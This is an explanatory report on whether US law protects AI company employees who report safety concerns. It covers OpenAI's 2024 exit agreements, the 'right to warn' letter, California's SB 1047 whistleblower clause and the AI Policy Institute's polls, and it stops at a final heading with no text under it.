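# Public support for legal protections for AI company whistleblowers

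## What whistleblower law protects and where AI employees fall outside it

A whistleblower is a worker who reports misconduct or danger at an employer, whether to a manager, the government or the public. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for some of these reports. No such law in the United States dealt specifically with artificial intelligence companies in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pressed departing employees to sign away their right to criticise it. A few polls have since asked Americans whether the law should protect AI employees who report safety concerns. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US group that advocates AI safety regulation, commissioned the three main polls, and 69% of respondents in each favoured protection. But AIPI asked a different question each time, and "protecting whistleblowers" can mean several different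 things in law.

### How a whistleblower statute works

The Congressional Research Service, in *Selected State Statutes on Whistleblower Protections*, quotes a law dictionary that defines a whistleblower act as a law "protecting employees from retaliation for properly disclosing employer wrongdoing". Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or other punishment for a report. The word "properly" matters because every statute sets conditions on who may report, what they may report and to whom.

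Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, is a fairly full example of whistleblower protection. It covers employees, former employees and individual contractors. It protects a report if the worker reasonably believes that the employer is breaking a law or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The worker may report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, the worker must normally try in good faith to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This isn't required if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

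If the employer retaliates, the worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court may order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages and benefits, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It may add punitive damages if the violation was wilful.

Many federal whistleblower statutes require workers to go to an agency first, usually the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. OSHA can order an employer to reinstate the worker, pay back wages and restore benefits. The process can be slow. OSHA spent nearly four years investigating a complaint from John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a report that urged Congress to pass an AI whistleblower law.

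### The American patchwork in 2024

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal think tank LawAI, says that federal law does not protect private-sector whistleblowers by default. Congress has passed protections one industry or subject at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives the examples of nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. As of April 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* listed more than sixty laws, including protections related to asbestos in schools, shipping containers, seafarers and Olympic athletes, but none for AI.

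These laws also differ in which reports they protect. Some protect only reports that the employer broke a law. Others also protect reports of danger. A railroad, for example, may not punish an employee for reporting, in good faith, "a hazardous safety or security condition", even if the condition breaks no rule. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 similarly protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

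In 2024, federal protection for AI employees who reported wrongdoing came mainly from securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, among other offences, to a supervisor or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who may also receive a reward. Neither law is about dangerous technology, so an employee has to present a safety concern as a deception of investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that a company that never made a public safety commitment cannot have broken one, which leaves the employee with nothing to report under these laws.

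State law mattered more, especially in California, where most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) applies to employers generally and bars them from retaliating against an employee who reports to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. An employer that retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, on top of other remedies. LawAI calls the statute "quite strong", which is true for reports of lawbreaking.

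Illinois, too, protected only reports of violations until the start of 2025, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* extended protection to reports of dangers to employees, public health or safety. New York already protected reports of such dangers.

In addition to the statutes, 44 states recognise a judge-made "public policy exception", by Wilson and colleagues' count. It bars employers from firing someone for a reason that offends clearly established public policy. It is uncertain how much this helps whistleblowers. LawAI thinks that whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety, but Wilson and colleagues report that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation. LawAI concedes that workers will often struggle to predict the outcome, even with a lawyer.

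### Contracts and trade secrets

Besides any statute against retaliation, an employee has to consider the agreements they have signed and what the law treats as the company's property.

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person from revealing an employer's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person from criticising the employer, even based on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to be the test case. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the company would lose.

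Trade secrets are a narrower category than confidential information. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as business or technical information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. A model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves) are an obvious candidate. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that confidential information also includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Wilson and colleagues add that a company's method of safety testing might be a trade secret, while the finding that a model is dangerous might not be.

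Congress added a whistleblower exception to trade secret law in 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, a person is immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A similar exception covers court documents filed under seal. Neither exception covers a disclosure to a newspaper or a confidential report to a regulator about something dangerous but legal.

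California's statute also has a trade-secret clause, but it favors the employer. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. Read literally, this means an employee who used a trade secret to report a crime could be immune from a trade-secret suit but still have trouble challenging a dismissal under that section.

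### A dangerous model that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer tests a new model for an AI company and finds, to borrow LawAI's example, that with a little jailbreaking (prompting designed to get around a model's safeguards) it gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. No statute forbids the release, and the engineer wants to tell someone. In 2024, whether state whistleblower law would have barred the company from punishing her depended on where she worked and whom she told.

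| Whom she tells | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | No | Yes | No (yes from 2025) |
| A government agency | No | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | No (yes from 2025) |
| A journalist or the public | No | No | No |

California law matters most here because most of these engineers work there. It requires the engineer to believe that the company is violating some law, though she can be wrong if her mistake is reasonable. In this case, she believes only that the company is doing something reckless. A creative lawyer might find a violation. Bullock and Arnold consider a similar case, in which a company releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks and publicly misstates its test results. They think a prosecutor might prosecute the company successfully after a disaster, but call the illegality "at the very least highly uncertain". An engineer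 who spoke up would therefore risk her job without knowing whether the law protected her.

The engineer's position changes if the company is publicly traded and has told shareholders that the model passed its safety tests. She can then report a suspected fraud, and Sarbanes-Oxley may protect her when she tells her supervisor or the government. The law may apply because someone lied to investors, although the model is as dangerous as before.

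In New York, the danger alone is enough to protect her report, but what she attaches to it could still expose her to a lawsuit. If she sends an agency the company's training methods, the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not apply, because she suspects no violation of law. New York's Section 740 contains no such immunity. The company could not lawfully fire her for the report, but it might still sue over the attachment, and a court would have to decide whether the suit was itself retaliation. Prosecution is less likely, because the federal crime of trade-secret theft (18 U.S.C. § 1832) requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.

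None of the three states protects her if she goes to the press. Federal employees have more freedom to do so. According to *Whistleblower Protections* (2026), the usual audiences for their reports include "even the media".

AI employees complained about this lack of protection for reporting lawful dangers in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold think this is to be expected with a new technology, and they compare it to the case of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled that Napster's practices were illegal, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005.

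### Four questions inside one

The legal detail above suggests that whether the law should protect AI whistleblowers is really at least four questions, and that a sensible person could answer them differently. A clear majority of people polled can say yes to the general question without addressing each one separately.

A ban on retaliation is the easiest measure to accept because it does not stop a company from releasing a product or require it to run any test. Bullock and Arnold note that a company can comply simply by not punishing people who make lawful reports.

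A ban on retaliation does not settle whether the law should override NDAs. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, but does not mention contracts. LawAI concluded that the same phrase in a draft of SB 53, a later California bill, probably would not cover an NDA signed by an individual employee. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, no agreement can waive the rights the law grants. The objection to overriding NDAs is freedom of contract, since American law usually lets competent adults sign away their rights unless doing so conflicts with an important public policy.

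A whistleblower law can protect only reports of legal violations, or it can also protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, or of a still wider range of risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the Senate bill of May 2025, uses the "substantial and specific" standard. That standard would cover the engineer with the bioweapon results, but Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that it would probably not cover a colleague with a general fear that AI systems will escape human control in ten years. Much of the public argument about AI is about such fears, so a survey respondent who has them in mind may be endorsing a broader law than anyone has drafted.

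Even supporters of whistleblowers disagree about whether the law should protect disclosures to the public as well as to the government. The June 2024 letter asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Wilson and colleagues would let whistleblowers take trade secrets to regulators and Congress but keep public disclosure of them illegal. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away the people who knew them. It also warns that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues reply that the fear of leaks may be overblown, because there are few known cases in which a whistleblower harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets. In those cases, they write, the secret was part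 of the wrongdoing.

These distinctions affect how to read the polls, because someone who thinks a company should not fire an engineer for writing to a regulator may still object to her posting its test results online.

### Basic polling terms

A poll's toplines are its overall results, with the question wording, and its crosstabs are the same results broken down by group, such as party. The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. If a pollster picks 1,000 people at random and opinion is evenly split, 95% of such samples will land within about 3.1 percentage points of the true figure (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000)). For a subgroup of 300, the margin grows to about 5.7 points. Pollsters use weighting to correct imbalances in the sample. If it has too few young people, for example, each young respondent counts for more. Weighting also makes the results less precise.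 The design effect is the factor by which it raises the sampling variance, and a design effect of 1.5 would increase the 3.1-point margin to 3.8. These calculations assume a random sample, but many online polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys. Weighting can correct the panel's mix of ages or parties without making its members typical in other ways. A margin of error for an opt-in poll is therefore an approximation that depends on the pollster's assumptions, and in any poll it excludes the effect of question wording on the answers.

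## May and June 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements, the "right to warn" letter and the first poll

AIPI's first poll on AI whistleblowers ran from 1 to 5 June 2024, after weeks of bad publicity for OpenAI. In May, two leaders of the company's safety research resigned, and the press published the terms of its exit agreements. On 4 June, during the poll, thirteen current and former AI company employees published their "right to warn" letter.

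### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. He announced his departure on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, saying he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He did not mention OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement until the following month. On 11 May, he confirmed in a comment on the forum that he had refused to sign it, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. By refusing, he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

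"I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," Kokotajlo wrote, adding that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still bound him, so his refusal left him free to give opinions and discuss public facts, but not to reveal what he had seen inside the company.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the central passage on his blog. The agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for an agreed period. OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay, which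 is much harsher than withholding a farewell bonus. The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders heard of the agreement so late, and from a man who had not signed it.

OpenAI retreated within a week. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and should have. Four days later Vox reported on leaked company documents. According to Gizmodo's summary, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such threats. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but his signature made his account harder to accept.

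On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the language from its exit paperwork and to release former employees from their non-disparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

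It is unclear how many people this freed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI released a majority of past employees, while an Associated Press story in Newsday reported that it released all of them. Bloomberg's version fits better with the exception for mutual agreements. AIWI counts only five people who have disclosed their release, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. The low count is weak evidence that the others remain bound, because most of them had little reason to announce their release, and some may have been unsure whether they could mention an agreement whose existence they had promised to keep secret.

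OpenAI's retreat was also voluntary. Bullock and Arnold point out that its promises did not change the law, so any other AI company could still propose equally broad terms. At least one competitor, Anthropic, already had similar terms. After a public discussion in July 2024, Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that the company had been removing non-disparagement language from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce such language in agreements people had already signed.

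### AIPI's poll of 18 May

AIPI surveyed 1,089 registered voters on 18 May, the day after the Vox report, but asked about a different OpenAI story. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who together led the "superalignment" team, had just resigned. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team.

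*Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch, Support Federal Legislation*, AIPI's release on this poll, describes how the group briefed respondents before asking for their views. It showed them videos of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had just launched, and told them about the departures, the end of the team and Leike's complaint that his researchers had lacked the resources they needed. After that, 47% said the developments made them view OpenAI less favourably, 44% said they made no difference and 9% said they made them view it more favourably. The margin of error was 5.2 points, so the first two groups are too close to rank. A larger share, 59%, said the developments strengthened the case for government regulation of AI companies.

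The release mentions no question about the exit agreements or whistleblowers, possibly because the Vox story was only a day old. More than two in five voters who heard an unflattering summary of events at OpenAI, written by a group that wants regulation, said it made no difference to their view of the company. The poll can't show how many voters had already noticed these events. No poll from May 2024 therefore measured what Americans thought of a company that would take back an employee's equity for criticising it.

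### The letter of 4 June

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, organised the open letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox report and represented the group without charge.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name. The well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

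The signatories reasoned from who knows what. AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but in June 2024 they had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people able to hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stopped those people from speaking. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they asked companies to commit to four principles:

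1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are appropriately protected.
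4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle, at least on paper, twelve days earlier. The fourth is the most demanding, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they wrote, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

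OpenAI replied to the letter that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous "integrity hotline", which AIWI dates to April 2024. Under the letter's proposal, employees would have to try the hotline before going to a newspaper only if it was an adequate process. The signatories had asked for a channel that reached regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board, and a company hotline doesn't obviously do that. Ziegler told CNN that it was hard to tell from outside how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments, given the commercial pressure to move quickly.

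The letter is also unclear about trade secrets, because the third principle makes an exception for them and the fourth does not. The two are consistent if the fourth covers only confidential information that is not a trade secret, such as an internal warning that managers ignored. The signatories may have meant that, but they didn't write it. If an employee wanted to publish test results that a company regarded as a trade secret, the employee could cite the fourth principle, but the company could cite the third to object.

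All four principles are requests to companies. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow, but they did not propose a new statute in the letter. In Newsday, Ziegler said he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the leading companies to accept more oversight and transparency. He also said he had not been afraid to speak up internally during his years at OpenAI. According to the same story, several signatories had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts catastrophic risk from AI among its causes. Readers who think the movement exaggerates the danger might doubt the signatories' warnings, but that would hardly be a reason to let a company punish people for giving them.

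### AIPI's poll of 1 to 5 June

AIPI surveyed 1,481 voters nationwide, in English, and published the results in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, a release mainly about safety testing and the Senate's "road map" for AI policy. The whistleblower result is one of several bullet points, next to 80% support for requiring AI labs to guard their models against theft. The release does not mention OpenAI, the exit agreements or the letter.

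According to that bullet point, 69% of voters supported regulation making it illegal for an AI company to retaliate against an employee who publicly leaks information suggesting that the company is compromising safety. Support was 75% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans.

If AIPI's reported margin of error of 5.0 points is right, overall support was between about 64% and 74%, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to have turned a minority into a majority. A simple random sample of 1,481 people would have a margin of only about 2.5 points. The larger margin suggests that weighting reduced the poll's precision considerably, although AIPI did not explain in the release how it recruited or weighted its respondents.

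Only the release's paraphrase of the question is readily available, without the exact wording, the answer options or the shares opposed and unsure. The remaining 31% could be mostly opponents or mostly people with no opinion. In the same release, AIPI reported that 70% favoured regulations to prevent AI misinformation and 7% opposed them, leaving 23% who took neither side. If voters answered the whistleblower question in the same way, few of them opposed protection. But opposition may well have been higher, because many people dislike leaks, while almost nobody defends misinformation.

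AIPI says one question in this poll forced voters to choose among four approaches to AI policy, but it reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures and 24% preferred self-regulation, which adds up to 104%. AIPI may have combined overlapping answers or let people pick more than one. Either way, the release describes the questions imprecisely, and the whistleblower question may have included conditions or arguments that the bullet point leaves out. This is another reason to want the original wording.

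#### What the timing rules out

The 69% can't be read as the public's response to the letter, because three of the five days of fieldwork came before the letter appeared on 4 June. Some respondents may have answered after the news broke, but AIPI does not report how many people it interviewed each day, so there is no way to separate them from the rest. Measuring the letter's effect would require asking the same question before and after 4 June, with enough respondents in each period to compare.

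The exit agreements are a more plausible influence, because the story was two weeks old when the poll began. AIPI's release does not indicate whether respondents had heard of the agreements or whether the questionnaire described them. In May, AIPI had told respondents about events at OpenAI before asking for their opinions. If it did so again in June, the 69% reflects that information as well as respondents' existing views.

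#### Support for the most demanding kind of disclosure

As AIPI paraphrased it, the question is about leaks to the public. These are the hardest disclosures to defend, and the California, New York and Illinois statutes do not protect them. According to Bullock and Arnold, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced a year after the poll, would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups either.

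The paraphrased item also goes further than the letter. The signatories wanted employees to try an adequate internal or official channel first, where one existed, and to avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily. The item includes neither condition. It requires only that the information "suggest" that the company is compromising safety, whereas New York's statute would require a reasonable belief that there was a substantial and specific danger. Taken literally, the item would protect an engineer who posted a model's dangerous test results online, along with the prompts that produced them, without trying any other channel first.

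Probably few of the 69% were thinking about trade secrets, or about a leak that helps someone misuse the model, since nothing in the paraphrase would prompt them to. The word "leak" may put some people off, but "compromising safety" encourages support because it leads them to picture an employee who is right. The result is good evidence that most voters would side with such an employee against a company that punished her. It is much weaker evidence that they would protect an employee who was mistaken, or one who could have gone to a regulator instead.

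A narrower proposal might poll at least as well, since people willing to protect a leak to newspapers would probably also protect a confidential report to a government agency. This is an inference, because AIPI's release includes no such comparison.

The item also does not fully match the OpenAI controversy. It concerns an employee who leaks information, whereas Kokotajlo had left the company and had leaked nothing. He stood to lose equity he had earned before leaving because he had refused to promise his silence. A ban on retaliation could cover that if it included former employees and counted the loss of equity as punishment. A respondent who heard only the paraphrased question would have no reason to consider either point, or whether the law should void the agreement itself.

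### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July it became public that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had separately complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. Some accounts date the complaint to July, but the whistleblowers' lawyer, Kohn (2024), explained in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his firm had filed it earlier and followed up with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The Washington Post reported on that letter on 13 July.

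An SEC rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to communicate with the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts themselves broke this rule, so their legal argument did not depend on whether any AI system was dangerous. Their law firm, KKC, listed four faults in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC. Employees also needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements secret, and had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created to encourage such reports.

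The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, make the company tell past and current employees about their right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement. They did not think OpenAI's promises in May had settled the matter. Their letter cited a 2015 case in which the SEC sanctioned the contractor KBR over a restrictive confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct it and contact employees who had signed it.

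Even if the SEC had granted all of this, the engineer with the bioweapon results would have gained little, because the rule covers only reports of possible securities violations.

Their complaint drew in Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of work on whistleblower law, who would later write a broader bill. The whistleblowers gave him their letter to Gensler, and his office passed a copy to the Associated Press. "OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements must change," he said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, citing both the complaint and the June open letter. He asked OpenAI to say by 15 August whether it had removed the restrictive provisions, and how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to disclose information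 to federal authorities. According to AIWI, the SEC has not publicly disclosed whether it acted on the complaint.

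## August 2024: Californians asked how broad the protection should be

In the summer of 2024, California came close to protecting AI employees who report dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February by San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, mainly covered safety testing but also contained a whistleblower clause. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked legislators to narrow the clause. AIPI then asked California voters whether they preferred broad or narrow protection, and 69% chose broad.

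### What the clause would have done

SB 1047 would have applied to developers of "covered models", which cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Each developer would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol for testing its models and preventing "critical harm". Such harms included a biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

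In the bill text that the California Legislature published on 5 June, the whistleblower clause, Section 22607, protected only employees who told the state's Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's safety rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis dated 18 June, opens with a long quotation from the "right to warn" letter and records Wiener's commitment to expand the protections. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, helped add them because industry insiders had reported feeling muzzled by punitive NDAs, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

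The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* protected employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules. It also protected those with reasonable cause to believe that an AI model posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm", even if their employer was breaking no law. The engineer with the bioweapon results could have taken them to the Attorney General on that second ground.

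The clause also dealt with contracts more directly than Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code does. It barred a developer from using or enforcing "terms and conditions of employment", presumably including an NDA, to stop a protected report. But it did not mention former employees, so it is unclear how much it would have helped someone in Kokotajlo's position after he quit.

The clause did not protect an employee who went to a newspaper. Instead, it allowed the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner to publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if they concluded that this served the public interest. Before publishing, they would have to remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public.

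The developer had to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each person who used it a monthly update on the investigation. Contractors' staff who worked on covered models could use the channel too. An employee could ask a court for an early order against retaliation, and the Attorney General could seek the Labor Code's existing civil penalty of up to $10,000, a modest amount for companies of this size.

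### Anthropic's case for a narrower clause

In a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Most of the letter was about other parts of the bill, but Anthropic proposed two changes to the whistleblower clause.

One change Anthropic wanted was for the clause to protect only reports that a company had made false statements about its safety protocol or had failed to follow it. Anthropic wrote that whistleblower protections "make sense", but that the clause's original wording was so broad that it could encourage "spurious" whistleblowing. It said employees might leak intellectual property or disrupt a company over matters that had little or nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic added that it did not intend to limit the protections already in California's Labor Code.

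This request followed from Anthropic's view of how the state should regulate AI. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a science for officials to dictate good practice. It wanted companies to write their own protocols, publish them and be honest about them, and to share liability if a catastrophe exposed a defective protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly enforce honesty, so Anthropic thought it logical to protect employees who could expose dishonesty. Anyone who accepts this view has another reason to worry about the phrase "unreasonable risk". Competent researchers can disagree about what a test result means, and under the broad clause a researcher who lost such an argument could take it to the Attorney General.

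Anthropic also asked legislators to narrow who could report under the clause by deleting every reference to "any contractor or subcontractor", which it thought could include anyone from data labellers to food vendors. It estimated that the clause would impose new requirements covering thousands and potentially hundreds of thousands of contractors and their employees. It also pointed out that the Labor Code's existing protections covered only employees.

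The argument about contractors is easier to accept than the one about subject matter. A caterer is unlikely to learn much about a model's dangers, although the final text extended the notice and internal-channel duties only to people working on covered models. Outside contractors who test a company's models for dangerous abilities, however, may know as much as its own staff. The bill specifically counted contractors who assess or manage critical risks as employees. Legislators could have met Anthropic's objection by protecting those contractors and leaving out caterers.

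A more serious problem with limiting reports to breaches of the protocol is that, under Anthropic's plan, each company would decide what its protocol contained. If a company wrote a weak one and followed it, the engineer with the bioweapon results would have no breach to report. Anthropic's list of cases in which the state could act before any harm also included "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". Anthropic did not explain why an employee who reported such a risk should go unprotected if the company had followed its protocol.

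### The case for breadth

Bauer-Kahan told The Markup that protections should extend beyond the known risks of advanced AI, because these systems may cause harms that nobody can yet predict. This is a good reason not to tie protection to a list of rules. Companies and legislatures can write rules only for dangers they have thought of, and employees are most useful when they notice other dangers.

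Kokotajlo supported the bill partly for its whistleblower protections. He said he had witnessed a safety violation at OpenAI in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. In his view, SB 1047 would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. His example doesn't settle the dispute with Anthropic, because Anthropic's narrow clause would probably have protected a report of the violation if the approval procedure had been part of a safety protocol.

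The Markup reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters about SB 1047 but said little about its whistleblower clause. OpenAI responded to questions by pointing to its own whistleblower policy.

Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments in August, but not these two. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. It still listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among its unresolved concerns, but thought the burdens would likely be manageable if the state enforced the bill judiciously.

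### AIPI's poll of 4 and 5 August

AIPI surveyed 1,000 California voters online, in English, on 4 and 5 August, between Anthropic's two letters. Its release, *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*, presents the results as a rejection of Anthropic's amendments. It reports that 69% believed whistleblower protections should be broad, "covering any concerns about safety and covering contractors", while 17% believed they should be narrow, covering only direct employees and violations of the company's safety and security policy. The remaining 14% chose neither.

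The reported margin of error is 4.9 points, which implies a design effect of about 2.5. This makes the poll roughly as precise as a random sample of 400 people, but sampling error still can't account for a 52-point lead.

In the release, AIPI summarises the question without quoting it and gives no party breakdown. It says that voters backed the existing provisions after hearing arguments from both sides, but does not reproduce the arguments about whistleblowers. It is therefore uncertain whether respondents heard Anthropic's concern about leaked intellectual property or knew that an AI company wanted the narrow version. Knowing that could have made them distrust the narrow version.

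Judging by the summary, respondents were asked only how broad the protection should be, not whether there should be any. Opponents of any whistleblower law had no obvious answer and may have picked "narrow" or declined to take a side. Many of the 17% may well support whistleblower protection. For the same reason, this 69% does not confirm the 69% in AIPI's June poll, which was about leaks to the public. The August summary does not specify whom the employee tells.

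#### Two choices in one question

Anthropic had proposed its two changes separately and for different reasons. AIPI combined them, so that respondents had to accept or reject both together. The possible positions look like this:

| | Only violations of the safety policy | Any safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct employees only** | Narrow option: 17% | Not offered |
| **Contractors as well** | Not offered | Broad option: 69% |

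Voters who wanted to protect employees who raised any safety concern, but saw no reason to include contractors, had to decide which point mattered more. So did voters who wanted to include contractors but protect only reports of violations. The 69% must include some people who wanted both extensions and some who wanted only one, and the result doesn't show how many were in each group.

The 69% figure doesn't prove that either extension had majority support on its own. It is very unlikely, but possible, that half of the 69% cared only about contractors and the other half only about the range of concerns, in which case each extension had the support of about 35% of voters. "Any concerns about safety" probably attracted most of the support, because it is easy to understand and hard to dislike, while few people have firm opinions about the legal status of subcontractors. This is a guess about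 how people read the question, which AIPI could have tested by asking about each extension separately, or by showing each of the four combinations to a random quarter of the sample.

Voters were choosing between an option broader than SB 1047 and one narrower than Anthropic's amendment. The broad option covered "any concerns about safety", while the final bill protected only reports of broken safety rules and of risks on the scale of mass casualties or very large damage. The bill would usually not have protected an employee who raised concerns that a chatbot gave poor medical advice. The narrow option, as summarised, left out false statements about the protocol, which Anthropic wanted employees to be free to report. The result suggests that most voters leaned towards the bill's side of the dispute, but it does not show that they would have chosen the bill's clause over Anthropic's if they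 had read both.

Voters in the same poll seemed less sure about company secrets. Asked about the safety protocols that companies would have to publish, 51% said companies should not be able to redact information and 25% said they should. This two-to-one result against redaction is much closer than the four-to-one result on whistleblowers.

### Why support for the bill is not support for the clause

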